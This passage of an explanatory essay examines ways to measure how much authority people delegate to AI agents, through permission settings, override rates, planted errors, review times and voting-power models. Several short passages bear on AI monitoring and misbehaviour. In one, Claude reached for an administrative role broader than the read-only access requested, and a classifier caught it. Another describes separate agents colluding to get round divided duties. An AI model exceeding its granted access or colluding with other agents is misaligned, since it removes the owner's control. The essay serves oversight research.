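A third possibility is that the people who reach 750 sessions were different from the beginning. The data cover only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study on February 18, 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. Suppose 10% of new users are this keen and use auto-approve in 42% of their sessions from the first day, while everyone else uses it in 18%. New users then average about 20%. If only the keen users reach 750 sessions, the figure at that point is 42%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Following the same people from their first session would show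 how much of the rise comes from this difference.

A share of sessions is also a flow. Rules that users save in their settings are closer to a stock, because they stay in force until somebody removes them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets Claude run some shell commands without asking. (Shell commands are typed instructions that can do almost anything the user can do on the computer.)

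Many of these rules are broader than they look. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which has nearly the same effect because a Python program can delete files or run other commands. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, about 48% of active users had in effect given Claude permission to run anything, and in the second, about 24% had.

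In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from manual approval to "auto mode". In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users who had set a different default kept it.

A change like this can greatly increase delegation without anyone becoming more trusting. Suppose 60% of users never touch their settings, and half of the others choose to let the agent act without asking. The new default raises the share of users who work that way from 20% to 80%. A measure of cumulative delegation should include this rise because the AI has more authority, but the rise is not evidence that users trust the AI more.

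For some users, the new default may have narrowed what Claude can do unchecked. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow any code, so a user who had let Claude run any Python program now has a classifier checking those programs. The old rule stays in the settings file and takes effect again as soon as the user leaves auto mode. Counting saved rules would therefore overstate what Claude can do unchecked now, though it would show what it could do if the user left auto mode.

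Defaults matter for developers too. Cihon and colleagues found that most of the applications they studied kept AutoGen's default oversight settings. One exception was Composio, which consistently overrode the default of running agents' code in a protected container.

Outside Claude Code, the evidence is thinner. In the February study, 80% of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its API came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A call counts towards the 80% whether its agent had one weak restriction or ten strict ones, so the figure doesn't measure how much discretion the agents had.

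### Permissions that nobody uses

Companies that rent computing power in the cloud often compare the permissions they have granted with those in use. The simplest measure is

unused share = (permissions granted − permissions used) / permissions granted.

If an agent has 200 permissions and used 12 of them in the past 90 days, the unused share is 94%. Microsoft's Permission Creep Index was a more elaborate version of this measure. It scored users and software from 0 to 100, with higher scores for those that had risky permissions they weren't using. Microsoft retired Entra Permissions Management, the product built around the index, on October 1, 2025, but other companies can compare granted and used permissions from their own access records.

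This kind of measure can help find permissions to withdraw. An agent often runs under an employee's own login, which lets it reach everything the employee can, including systems unrelated to its task. An agent setting up access may also request more than it needs. In one case inside Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The auto mode classifier caught the mismatch.

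A principal who wants to track delegation should record the number of permissions granted and the number used separately, because the unused share doesn't measure how much authority the AI has. If the agent starts using all 200 permissions, the unused share drops from 94% to zero, but the agent is still permitted to do the same things. If its owner instead withdraws 150 permissions that it never used, the unused share falls only to 76%, although the agent has lost three-quarters of its permissions.

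The length of the period checked also affects which permissions appear unused. An agent that files a company's annual tax return uses that permission once a year, so a 90-day check will usually list it as unused. Withdrawing the permission would reduce the company's risk for most of the year, but somebody would have to remember to restore it before the next filing.

### Why permissions don't add up

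Two permissions together can allow actions that neither allows alone. Suppose the shop's bank lets anyone with access to the account pay the shop's 12 existing suppliers, but emails a code to the owner before it accepts a new payee. An AI with access only to the account can pay just those 12 suppliers, and an AI with access only to the email can read the code but can't use it. An AI with access to both can approve new payees, so it can send the shop's money to anybody.

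As with control over prices and stock, adding separate weights for the two permissions would miss their combined effect, which here is the power to add new payees. Cihon and colleagues similarly argue that a software agent's potential impact depends on how its actions and its environment interact. The ability to run any code is much more dangerous on a machine with open access than inside a container with no network connection.

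How much authority a permission adds depends on which permissions the AI already has. For example, an AI might need access to both payments and email to pay strangers. Whichever permission the owner grants second then gives the AI this ability. An owner who judges each request separately could approve the second permission as a small convenience, without noticing what it adds to the first.

Checking every combination of permissions quickly becomes impractical. Ten permissions form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and some dangerous combinations involve three or more. It is easier for the owner to start from outcomes. She could list the ten things she least wants the AI to be able to do without her, such as paying a stranger, deleting the customer records or signing a lease, and check how many its current permissions together make possible. If payments alone allow one of the ten, email alone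 allows two others and both together allow six, then three of the six require both permissions.

Accountants have long dealt with the same problem by dividing duties, so that the person who approves an invoice can't also pay it. Dividing duties between AI agents works only if the agents can't help each other. If one agent reads the shop's email, another makes its payments, and the two can exchange messages, they can add a new payee together even though neither has permission to do so alone.

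## What does it show when a principal overrides the AI, or never does?

A permission describes what the AI may do if nobody steps in. The *override rate* is the share of the AI's decisions or recommendations that the principal rejects, changes or stops.

A principal can step in before the AI acts, while it is acting or afterwards. The wholesaler's AI handles 200 orders a day, or 1,000 in a five-day week. It submits 200 of the week's orders to a manager for approval and processes the other 800 without asking.

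| Form of override | What the manager does in a week | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection before the action | Turns down 10 orders | 200 submitted for approval | 5% |
| Interruption during it | Stops 5 orders partway through | 990 started | 0.5% |
| Reversal after it | Cancels 15 orders | 985 completed | 1.5% |
| Any override | Overrides 30 orders | 1,000 handled | 3% |

Suppose the manager stops approving orders in advance and instead reverses the same ten bad ones after they go through. The rejection rate falls to zero and the reversal rate rises to 2.5%, but she still overrides 3% of all orders. If the wholesaler published only its rejections, she would seem to have given up much of her control.

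The override rate also depends on whether it is counted per request or per turn. If a programmer rejects 5% of an AI's requests for approval and the AI makes ten requests in each turn, he rejects at least one request in about 40% of turns (1 − 0.95^10, if the rejections are independent), so he could report his override rate as either 5% or 40%.

A principal may concentrate overrides on the decisions that matter most. If the manager's 30 overrides are all on $10,000 orders and the other 970 orders are worth $200 each, her overrides cover 3% of the orders but 61% of their total value.

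### Why a low rate has two readings

Suppose the manager overrides 2% of orders. The AI may be very good, or she may be paying very little attention. These figures are for 1,000 orders:

| | Good AI, careful manager | Poor AI, inattentive manager |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the AI gets wrong | 20 (2%) | 200 (20%) |
| Errors the manager catches | 20 (all) | 20 (a tenth) |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong orders that go out | 0 | 180 |

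If *w* is the share of decisions the AI gets wrong and *c* is the share of those errors that the manager catches, the override rate is *w* × *c*. The log records only this product, so many combinations of *w* and *c* fit the same rate.

This assumes that she never rejects a good decision. But people who trust an AI too little, or themselves too much, also override accurate outputs, as *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) goes further and concludes that both laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse. If *f* is the share of correct decisions that the manager wrongly rejects, the override rate becomes

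*w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *f*.

If an AI is wrong 1% of the time, and its manager overrides half of its errors and 1.5% of its correct decisions, the override rate is again about 2%, but three-quarters of those overrides are mistakes.

An AI may also be overridden rarely because, like the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's account, it doesn't propose what it expects the principal to reject. If the manager once told the AI never to split an order between two warehouses, and it obeys, she controls that choice completely without overriding anything.

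Laws that require human oversight don't establish whether a principal who never overrides the AI is overseeing it or rubber-stamping its decisions. According to *The Flaws of Policies*, these laws consistently reject rubber-stamping as meaningful oversight but give no standard for telling the two apart.

### Planting known errors

The wholesaler can measure *c* directly by slipping orders it knows are wrong into the manager's queue and counting how many she rejects. Airports already test their security screeners this way, with software called threat image projection that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices.

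A manager who catches all 20 planted errors is probably careful, unlike one who catches only two. We can then estimate how often the AI is wrong by dividing the manager's override rate on ordinary decisions by her catch rate on planted errors. If she overrides 2% of ordinary decisions and catches 10% of planted errors, the AI is wrong about 20% of the time.

Twenty planted errors are enough to tell the two readings apart, but not to estimate the AI's error rate. A manager who catches two out of 20 could have a true catch rate from about 1% to 32%, so the AI's error rate could be as low as 6% or several times higher than 20%. If she catches 20 out of 200, that range narrows to about 6% to 15%, which puts the AI's error rate between about 13% and 33%.

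If she also rejects good orders, the wholesaler needs to measure *f* by mixing in orders it knows to be correct. The estimate then becomes

*w* = (override rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

In the example where the principal overrides 2% of the AI's decisions, catches 50% of its errors and wrongly rejects 1.5% of its correct decisions, this gives a true error rate of 0.5 / 48.5, or about 1%.

The test takes ten hours of the manager's time if she spends three minutes on each of 200 planted orders, and somebody else has to invent the orders. If she catches only a tenth, she approves the other 180, and the software must stop every one before it reaches a customer. A sole trader can't surprise herself, so she would need an accountant or a friend to plant the errors.

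The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A manager might spot every order for 10,000 bottles of ketchup from a small café but miss nearly every order sent to a customer's old address. Planting only oversized orders would make her look far more reliable than she is.

Planting errors can also make people more watchful. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a target in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The wholesaler should therefore plant errors sparingly. If the AI gets 20 orders in 1,000 wrong and the wholesaler adds 20 more errors, the manager has twice as many to find, and she may catch a larger share of them than she would in an ordinary week.

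Checking a random sample of the orders she approved avoids some of these problems, because the errors are real. A second person who checks 50 approved orders should find about nine errors in the inattentive case, where 180 of the 980 are wrong, and none in the careful case. But he finds any errors only after the goods have left, and he must be able to recognise a wrong order himself. For difficult decisions, that may take as long as making the decision from scratch.

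*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends known-wrong cases for training overseers, so the same cases could be used for both training and measurement. It also recommends that overriding the AI not hurt an overseer's career, which matters for measurement too. If the wholesaler pays its manager by the number of orders she clears, her catch rate partly reflects how much pay she loses with each rejection.

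### Interruptions and approvals in Claude Code

The published logs come mostly from Anthropic and include no planted errors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, but it doesn't describe the sample or give dates. People who see many prompts also tend to stop reading them closely.

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, with around 10 sessions, interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. The experienced users also turned on auto-approve more often. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each action in advance to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The wholesaler's manager made the same change when she stopped approving orders and started cancelling them.

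Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions, from 5% of turns to 9% as users gain experience, as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder reported the same study under a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The increase is large in relative terms, but even experienced users let Claude finish about 91% of turns.

The increase might disappear if Anthropic measured interruptions per action. In its later study of coding sessions, each prompt from a novice set off about five actions, and each from an expert about 12. If those figures applied here, new users would interrupt about once in 100 actions and experienced users about once in 130. That study compared users by expertise and this one by number of sessions, so the calculation shows only that longer turns could account for the whole rise. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which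 would need more human input.

Many interruptions aren't overrides. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by apparent cause. Most often, in 32% of cases, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone. If the same 32% applied to experienced users, they would be correcting Claude or giving it missing information in only about 3% of turns.

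Claude also stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping (35% of stops) is to offer the user a choice between approaches. The user then makes the decision herself, so there is nothing to override. An AI that asks before doubtful decisions can therefore have a lower override rate than one that guesses, even though it leaves more authority with the principal. Anthropic adds that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

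Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. This is better evidence for the favourable reading than a falling override rate alone, because inattention wouldn't by itself make more tasks succeed. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the staff may have become better at giving instructions. They are also unusually well placed to notice when Claude goes wrong, so their experience may not carry over to other users.

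The fall inside Anthropic is consistent with the rise among Claude Code's users because the two were measured differently. The Anthropic figure is for interventions per session over several months, while the Claude Code figure is for interrupted turns across users with different amounts of experience.

A fall in the override rate may also be temporary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back toward their earlier habits. Their override rate could rise over those years even if the tool's advice was just as good.

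### Decisions with nobody there to override them

People can override only the actions they have a chance to see. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic says this is likely because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give the AI more independence.

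Across all the tasks, people were involved in 73% of calls, a figure Anthropic treats as an upper bound. If people overrode 4% of the calls they were involved in, they would override about 3% of all calls (0.73 × 0.04) and none of the other 27%. A principal should therefore report how many decisions people could have overridden as well as how many they did override.

Average human involvement can also fall without anyone supervising a given task less closely. If a company's calls are split equally between the simplest and the most complex tasks, human involvement is 77% at Anthropic's rates. If complex tasks grow to 80% of its calls, involvement falls to 71%. The company's AI then does more work unwatched, but only because the mix of tasks has changed.

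### When software does the overriding

Companies that run very large numbers of agents have begun to automate overrides too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists oversight of agents as one of three things the company wants the public to be able to track. In August 2026, Mint reports, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an online monitor checked all their actions before they took effect. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000.

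A separate system reviews the agents' activity afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one to two transcripts per 1,000. If the two figures cover the same transcripts, the system reviews 50 to 100 million a week, and people see about one in every 1 to 2 million.

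Fifty cases a week comes to about 220 in August, or roughly one for every 4.5 million decisions. A case may involve many decisions, and staff can also correct agents during their ordinary work, so this isn't Anthropic's full rate of human override. It does show how little of the checking people could do themselves, since one person spending a second on each of a billion decisions would need nearly 32 years.

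Whether an automated block returns authority to the principal depends on what blocks the action. If Anthropic writes a rule that no agent may delete a certain database, and software enforces it, people made that decision in advance. If an AI model judges each action on its merits, authority over the blocked action has passed from one AI to another. A useful log would separately count blocks made by people, fixed rules and AI models.

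The block rate can be read in the same two ways as the manager's 2%. Perhaps only one decision in 47,000 deserved blocking, or perhaps the monitor missed most of those that did. Planting known errors also works for testing software, and is much easier. A manager may get tired or suspect a test when the week's cases look unusual, but a monitor can check a million planted cases without either problem.

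### Alerts that doctors click past

For decades, hospitals have used software whose warnings doctors usually override. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn of an allergy, a duplicate prescription or a dangerous combination. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

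At a 96% override rate, the software's advice takes effect at most once in 25 alerts, so it has very little real authority over prescriptions. A high override rate is easier to interpret as evidence about authority than a low one, because the recommendations mostly don't take effect, whatever the reason for the overrides.

Even a moderate override rate can overstate prescribing software's influence, because most prescriptions don't trigger an alert. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined about two million medication orders, which produced 157,483 alerts. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of the alerts and accepted the rest, which were equal in number to less than 4% of the orders.

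A high override rate doesn't show whether the person or the machine was right. Nanji and colleagues also had reviewers judge whether overrides were appropriate. Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and alerts about patients with poor kidney function at nearly the same rate (77.4% and 78.0%), but the reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. The hospital should probably show fewer allergy alerts and get its prescribers to read the kidney alerts.

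Inattention raises the override rate for drug warnings, because a tired doctor clicks past the warning and prescribes the drug anyway. It lowers the rate in Claude Code, where a tired programmer clicks "approve" and lets the AI go ahead. Interpreting an override rate therefore requires knowing what happens when the person pays no attention.

An override rate of zero may also mean that overriding is impossible. Some hospitals turn their most serious alerts into "hard stops", which doctors can't click past. The override rate for these alerts is zero, and the software has more authority over those prescriptions than it has anywhere else in the hospital.

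### Driverless cars and the wrong league table

California required companies that tested driverless cars on its public roads to report their *disengagements* each year. These were occasions when the car left autonomous mode because the technology failed or because the test driver had to take over for safety. Newspapers turned the reports into rankings. These three companies' figures cover the year to November 2019:

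| Company | Miles driven | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | 110 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 |

Baidu came out ahead of Waymo, although it had driven less than a tenth as far. A year earlier it had reported a disengagement about every 206 miles. An 88-fold improvement in one year suggests that the testing or the reporting had changed, though the cars may have improved too. Six disengagements are also too few for a reliable rate. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement.

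The reporting rule left companies to judge which disengagements were necessary for safety. Google's first report, for the period to November 2015, listed 341 disengagements over about 424,000 miles. Google said its cars switched out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons that it didn't have to report. A competitor that counted slightly more kinds of disengagement as necessary for safety could have reported several times as many from identical driving.

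The routes differed too. Cruise tested mainly in the crowded streets of San Francisco, while much of Waymo's Californian driving was in quieter suburbs. Companies could also do their most difficult testing in other states, where California's rule didn't apply. Waymo had just lost first place, so it had an obvious interest in dismissing the figures, but it made a sound argument that they gave no useful insight into its cars' abilities.

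The difficulty of the work also affects how often people override AI in offices. Suppose two wholesalers use the same AI, which gets 1% of repeat orders and 10% of unusual orders wrong, and their managers catch every error. If 90% of the orders the first company's AI handles are repeats, its manager overrides 1.9% of the AI's decisions. If half of the second company's are repeats, its manager overrides 5.5%. The company with the higher override rate has handed its AI more of the difficult decisions, so in one sense it has delegated more.

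A principal's override rate can rise because she gives the AI harder work after it does well on easy work. Having her review the AI's answers to a fixed set of test cases every year would separate this effect from a change in the AI or in her attention. She shouldn't see the same cases too often, or she will remember the answers.

The league tables also gave companies a reason to discourage test drivers from taking over, though a safety driver should not be reluctant to do so. A business that rewards low override rates could likewise discourage its reviewers from overriding the AI. If it rewards high rates instead, reviewers can raise theirs with trivial edits, such as changing a comma.

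### Time spent on each review

Software often already records how long a person spends on each review. A very short time can rule out careful reading, though a longer one doesn't prove it. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged the claims and the doctors signed off the denials. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. But nobody can open and assess a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the average is strong evidence that the doctors weren't reviewing individual cases, however often they agreed with the algorithm.

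Averages can also hide quick approvals. If a manager approves 90 orders in two seconds each and spends ten minutes on each of the other ten, her average is about 62 seconds, although her median is two seconds. A more informative measure is the share of approvals made faster than anyone could read the order.

Some quick approvals are reasonable, since a repeat order for napkins may need only two seconds. Comparing easy and difficult cases helps identify the careless ones. A manager who reads what she approves should take longer over an order with 40 products than over an order with one. If she spends four seconds on each, she probably isn't reading either order.

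*Measuring What Matters* (2026), a paper on AI tools for people looking for a home, combines the acceptance rate with whether users open the explanations that come with each recommendation. It treats users accepting recommendations at a high rate while seldom reading the explanations as the most reliable quantitative sign that they trust the AI without checking it. The wholesaler could likewise record whether the manager opened the customer's history before approving an unusual order.

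Reviewers tend to spend less time on each piece of work when the AI produces more and the number of reviewers stays the same. Human review of code has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A team with 100 hours a week for reviewing can spend 30 minutes on each of 200 changes, but only six minutes on each of 1,000. Unless the team hires more reviewers, lets the queue grow or leaves some changes unreviewed, the shorter reviews may well lower its override rate, and the company could mistake that for an improvement in the AI.

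Review time is easy to fake, because software can force a reviewer to wait 30 seconds before the "approve" button works, and she can spend them on her phone. It also doesn't measure skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automation weakens the abilities that overseers depend on. A manager who once spotted a bad order in a minute might, after three years of approving the AI's choices, study one for ten minutes and still let it through. The wholesaler would need to repeat the planted-error test to detect this decline.

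## How much does the AI decide when a human signs off?

Override rates and review times show what a person did with the AI's answer, but not what she would have decided without it. One way to find out is to ask for her estimate twice, before and after she sees the advice. Her *weight on advice* is the distance she moves toward the advice divided by the distance available:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

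Say the shop owner expects to sell 100 boxes of chocolates in December. The AI forecasts 200, and she orders 180. Her weight on advice is (180 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.8. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the forecast and 1 if she had adopted it.

A weight of 0.8 on the AI's forecast may be optimal. If both forecasts are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average gives the AI a weight of *h*² / (*h*² + *a*²), where *h* is the typical size of her errors and *a* the typical size of the AI's. If her errors are typically twice as large as the AI's, the best weight is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

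Different behavior can produce the same average weight. The average is 0.5 if ten shopkeepers each move halfway to the AI's advice, and also if five copy the AI and five ignore it. The weight is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice. If the owner's first estimate matches the AI's on 70 products out of 100, and she gives the AI a weight of 0.8 on the rest, the 0.8 describes only 30 of her 100 orders.

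A person can't move partway toward the AI's answer on a yes-or-no decision, so the nearest equivalent is how often she switches to it. If she first disagrees with the AI about 40 of 200 job applicants and then adopts its view on 30 of them, she has switched in 75% of disagreements, and the advice has changed 15% of all her decisions.

*Human aversion?* (2025) adapts the measure to a setting with two advisers, a human and a machine-learning system, and a language model as the decider. The adviser whose prediction is closer to the final one gets the higher weight. If the human predicted 100, the system predicted 200 and the final answer was 180, the system would get the higher weight. This version uses only the advisers' predictions and the final answer, so a decider who had settled on 180 before hearing either adviser would still seem to have relied on the system.

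People's opinions of advice are a poor measure of how they use it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes* (2026), participants decided how much to donate to charity after chatting with a language model or another person, or without any advice. They judged the model significantly more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but final donations did not differ across the three groups.

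That study didn't measure weight on advice, but its no-advice group allows a similar comparison. When asked directly, the model gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Suppose people without advice gave £40 on average. If the model had recommended £97 in conversation and people had given its advice a weight of 0.8, the average would have risen to about £86. Either the participants discounted the advice or the model recommended something else in conversation. Comparing averages could also miss advice that raised some donations and lowered others.

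Measuring weight on advice requires a person's first estimate, which people rarely write down in ordinary work. Asking for one could also change the result, because someone who has committed to a figure may be less willing to abandon it.

### The uncertainty left to the human

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure that needs no first opinion. It uses *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome known in advance has 0.

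Their general formula takes the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for somebody who knows everything the automation measured, concluded and selected. It then divides this by the total uncertainty about the outcome. When the human always has the final word, the formula reduces to

H(*X*|*Y*) / H(*X*),

where *X* is the human's action, *Y* is the automation's output, H(*X*) is the entropy of the action, and H(*X*|*Y*) is the entropy that remains once *Y* is known. The result is 1 if the AI's output is no help in predicting what the human does, and 0 if it predicts her action perfectly. Douer and Meyer call this the human's comparative *causal responsibility*, meaning her contribution to the outcome. How responsible she feels, or deserves to be held, is another matter.

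Consider a credit union whose AI recommends approving half of all loan applications and rejecting the other half. A loan officer makes the final decisions and follows the AI 90% of the time, whichever way it recommends. She also approves half of the applications overall, so H(*X*) is 1 bit. Once the AI's recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits.

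Her responsibility is therefore about 0.47. If she followed the AI 99% of the time, it would be about 0.08.

The score depends on how often the AI recommends approval as well as how often she agrees. Suppose the AI recommends approval for 90% of applications and she still follows each kind of recommendation 90% of the time. She now approves 82% of applications, H(*X*) falls to 0.68 bits, and her responsibility rises to 0.469 / 0.68 = 0.69. If the AI recommended approving everything, her responsibility would be 1 as long as she rejected some, because a constant recommendation doesn't help predict which ones she rejects.

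Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a schematic weapon system that classifies objects as targets or not, while a human decides whether to fire and can always overrule the system. They assumed that she knows how accurate it is and makes the best possible use of its output and her own observations. If the system was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, her responsibility fell below 20%. If it was more than three times as good, her responsibility was close to zero.

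The human's responsibility was higher when she and the system's designers disagreed about the costs of mistakes. With a system three times as good as the human, her responsibility was under 10% when their thresholds for firing were similar and 40–50% when the thresholds differed by a factor of more than ten. A human who cares much more than the designers about sparing civilians has a reason to discount even accurate advice. These figures were calculated for an ideally rational person rather than observed in soldiers. Still, like Aghion and Tirole's model, they show that someone can have the right to overrule a decision but very little influence over what happens.

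As a measure of who is in control, though, the formula has two serious failures. Here are three loan officers at the credit union:

| How the officer decides | Agreement with the AI | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI unless she finds a mistake in the file | 90% | 0.47 |
| Follows the AI without reading the file, except for a random tenth that she reverses | 90% | 0.47 |
| Judges every file herself and never looks at the AI's answer | 90% | 0.47 |

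The formula counts the second officer's random reversals as human control. If she ignored the AI's answers and tossed a coin for every application, her responsibility score would rise to 1, though she would be exercising no judgement. The formula understates the third officer's control. The AI has no influence on her, but she and the AI read the same files and usually reach the same conclusion, so the formula attributes more than half of the uncertainty in her decisions to the AI. If both were always right, her score would be zero.

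The credit union can tell the three officers apart by recording the AI's recommendation for every application but hiding it from the officer in a randomly chosen half. Suppose the first officer agrees with 75% of the hidden recommendations, the second with 50% and the third with 90%. Compared with the 90% agreement when recommendations are visible, that is a drop of 15 percentage points for the first, 40 for the second and none for the third. The advice changes at least that share of each officer's decisions, because seeing a recommendation may also lead an officer to reject it in some cases where they would otherwise have agreed.

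With 100 applications in each half, the first officer's 15-point drop would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so a small lender might need months of data. Customers whose applications fall in the hidden half may also get worse decisions if the AI is better than the officer.

### The chance of being decisive

Douer and Meyer considered and set aside an alternative that measures how close a person came to deciding the outcome. It gives each person a responsibility of 1 / (*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other people's actions, that would have made their action decisive. On a five-member board that decides by majority, each member of a 3–2 majority scores 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. After a 5–0 vote, two others would have had to switch first, so each member scores 1/3.

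They objected that this method looks back at one known set of actions, while a designer needs an average over everything that might happen. *Voting-power indices* provide such an average for formal rules. A voter's power is the probability that her vote is decisive, meaning that changing it would change the result. The best-known version, the Banzhaf index, treats every combination of the other votes as equally likely.

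An AI and a human can be treated as two voters on whether an action goes ahead:

| Rule | AI's power | Human's power |
|---|---|---|
| Both must consent | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only the AI's consent is needed | 1 | 0 |
| Either one's consent is enough | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under the first rule, each party's vote matters only when the other says yes. The second rule doubles the AI's power and removes the human's. The index changes as soon as the rule does, even if no decision has yet come out differently.

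The first and third rules get the same scores but are very different for a principal. Under the first, the owner can stop anything the AI proposes, while under the third she can act without the AI but can't stop it.

Voting-power indices also ignore habitual consent. An officer who has signed 10,000 AI recommendations in a row still has a power of 1/2 under the first rule, because the index treats every vote, including hers, as a coin toss. Using her actual record instead only partly fixes this. If she consents 99% of the time, the AI's vote is decisive 99% of the time. But if the AI recommends approval for half of all applications, her vote is still decisive 50% of the time, since she could have blocked every one of those approvals. The index measures her ability to change the outcome, whether or not she uses it. Voting power is therefore a measure of formal authority, which suits people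 who write constitutions.

It also doesn't distinguish between an AI that needs a signature before it acts and one that acts unless somebody objects, because in both cases the action goes ahead only if the human lets it. Douer and Meyer's formula also gives both the same score, so long as time plays no part. But suppose the owner is so busy that she leaves a tenth of the AI's proposals unread. Those proposals all go ahead if the AI can act unless she objects, and none do if it needs her signature.

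### Coalitions that can decide

Boards, committees and electorates make many important decisions, so Moon and Boudreaux model groups that include both humans and AIs. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. Its central concept for their purpose is the *decisive coalition*. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) defines a coalition as decisive if the group ranks one option above another whenever every member of the coalition does, regardless of what everyone else prefers. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if removing any member would make it no longer decisive.

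Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. A five-seat committee that decides by simple majority is small enough to work through. Any three members can carry a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions. Their composition changes as AIs take over seats:

| AI seats | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
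| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With three AI seats, one of the ten minimal coalitions contains no human, so the AIs can decide a matter even if both remaining humans object. The humans can no longer decide anything without an AI. The AIs' share of seats rises steadily down the table, but the number of all-AI coalitions stays at zero until AIs hold three seats, then rises quickly. Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics can help detect such nonlinear acceleration.

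The minimal size, by contrast, is three in every row. If two of five human members leave and nobody replaces them, a majority of the remaining three is two, so the minimal size falls from three to two even though every coalition is still human.

The distribution can reveal a change in the voting rule. The five-seat committee has 16 decisive coalitions, including larger majorities. If one seat goes to an AI that also gets a veto, only 11 remain, and the AI belongs to all of them. Yet the smallest decisive coalition still has three members, and the AI still has only one vote.

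Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways AI can erode human agency. In *disenfranchisement*, automation leaves fewer humans in decision-making roles, as when the two members leave. In *AI enfranchisement*, AIs gain decision-making power and join the groups that decide, as in the table. In *agenda control*, AI shapes which alternatives reach the people who decide. All three can happen in a committee at once, so a principal who tracked only the number of human seats could miss much of the change.

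The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) describes decision rules with a similar structure, under which a coalition wins exactly when it contains one particular group. Majority rule lacks this structure. In a group of five, members 1, 2 and 3 can win, and so can members 3, 4 and 5, but member 3, the only person in both coalitions, can't win alone. If the overlap of any two decisive coalitions were always decisive, repeatedly taking overlaps would leave a single smallest coalition. When that coalition has only one member, social choice theorists call the member a dictator.

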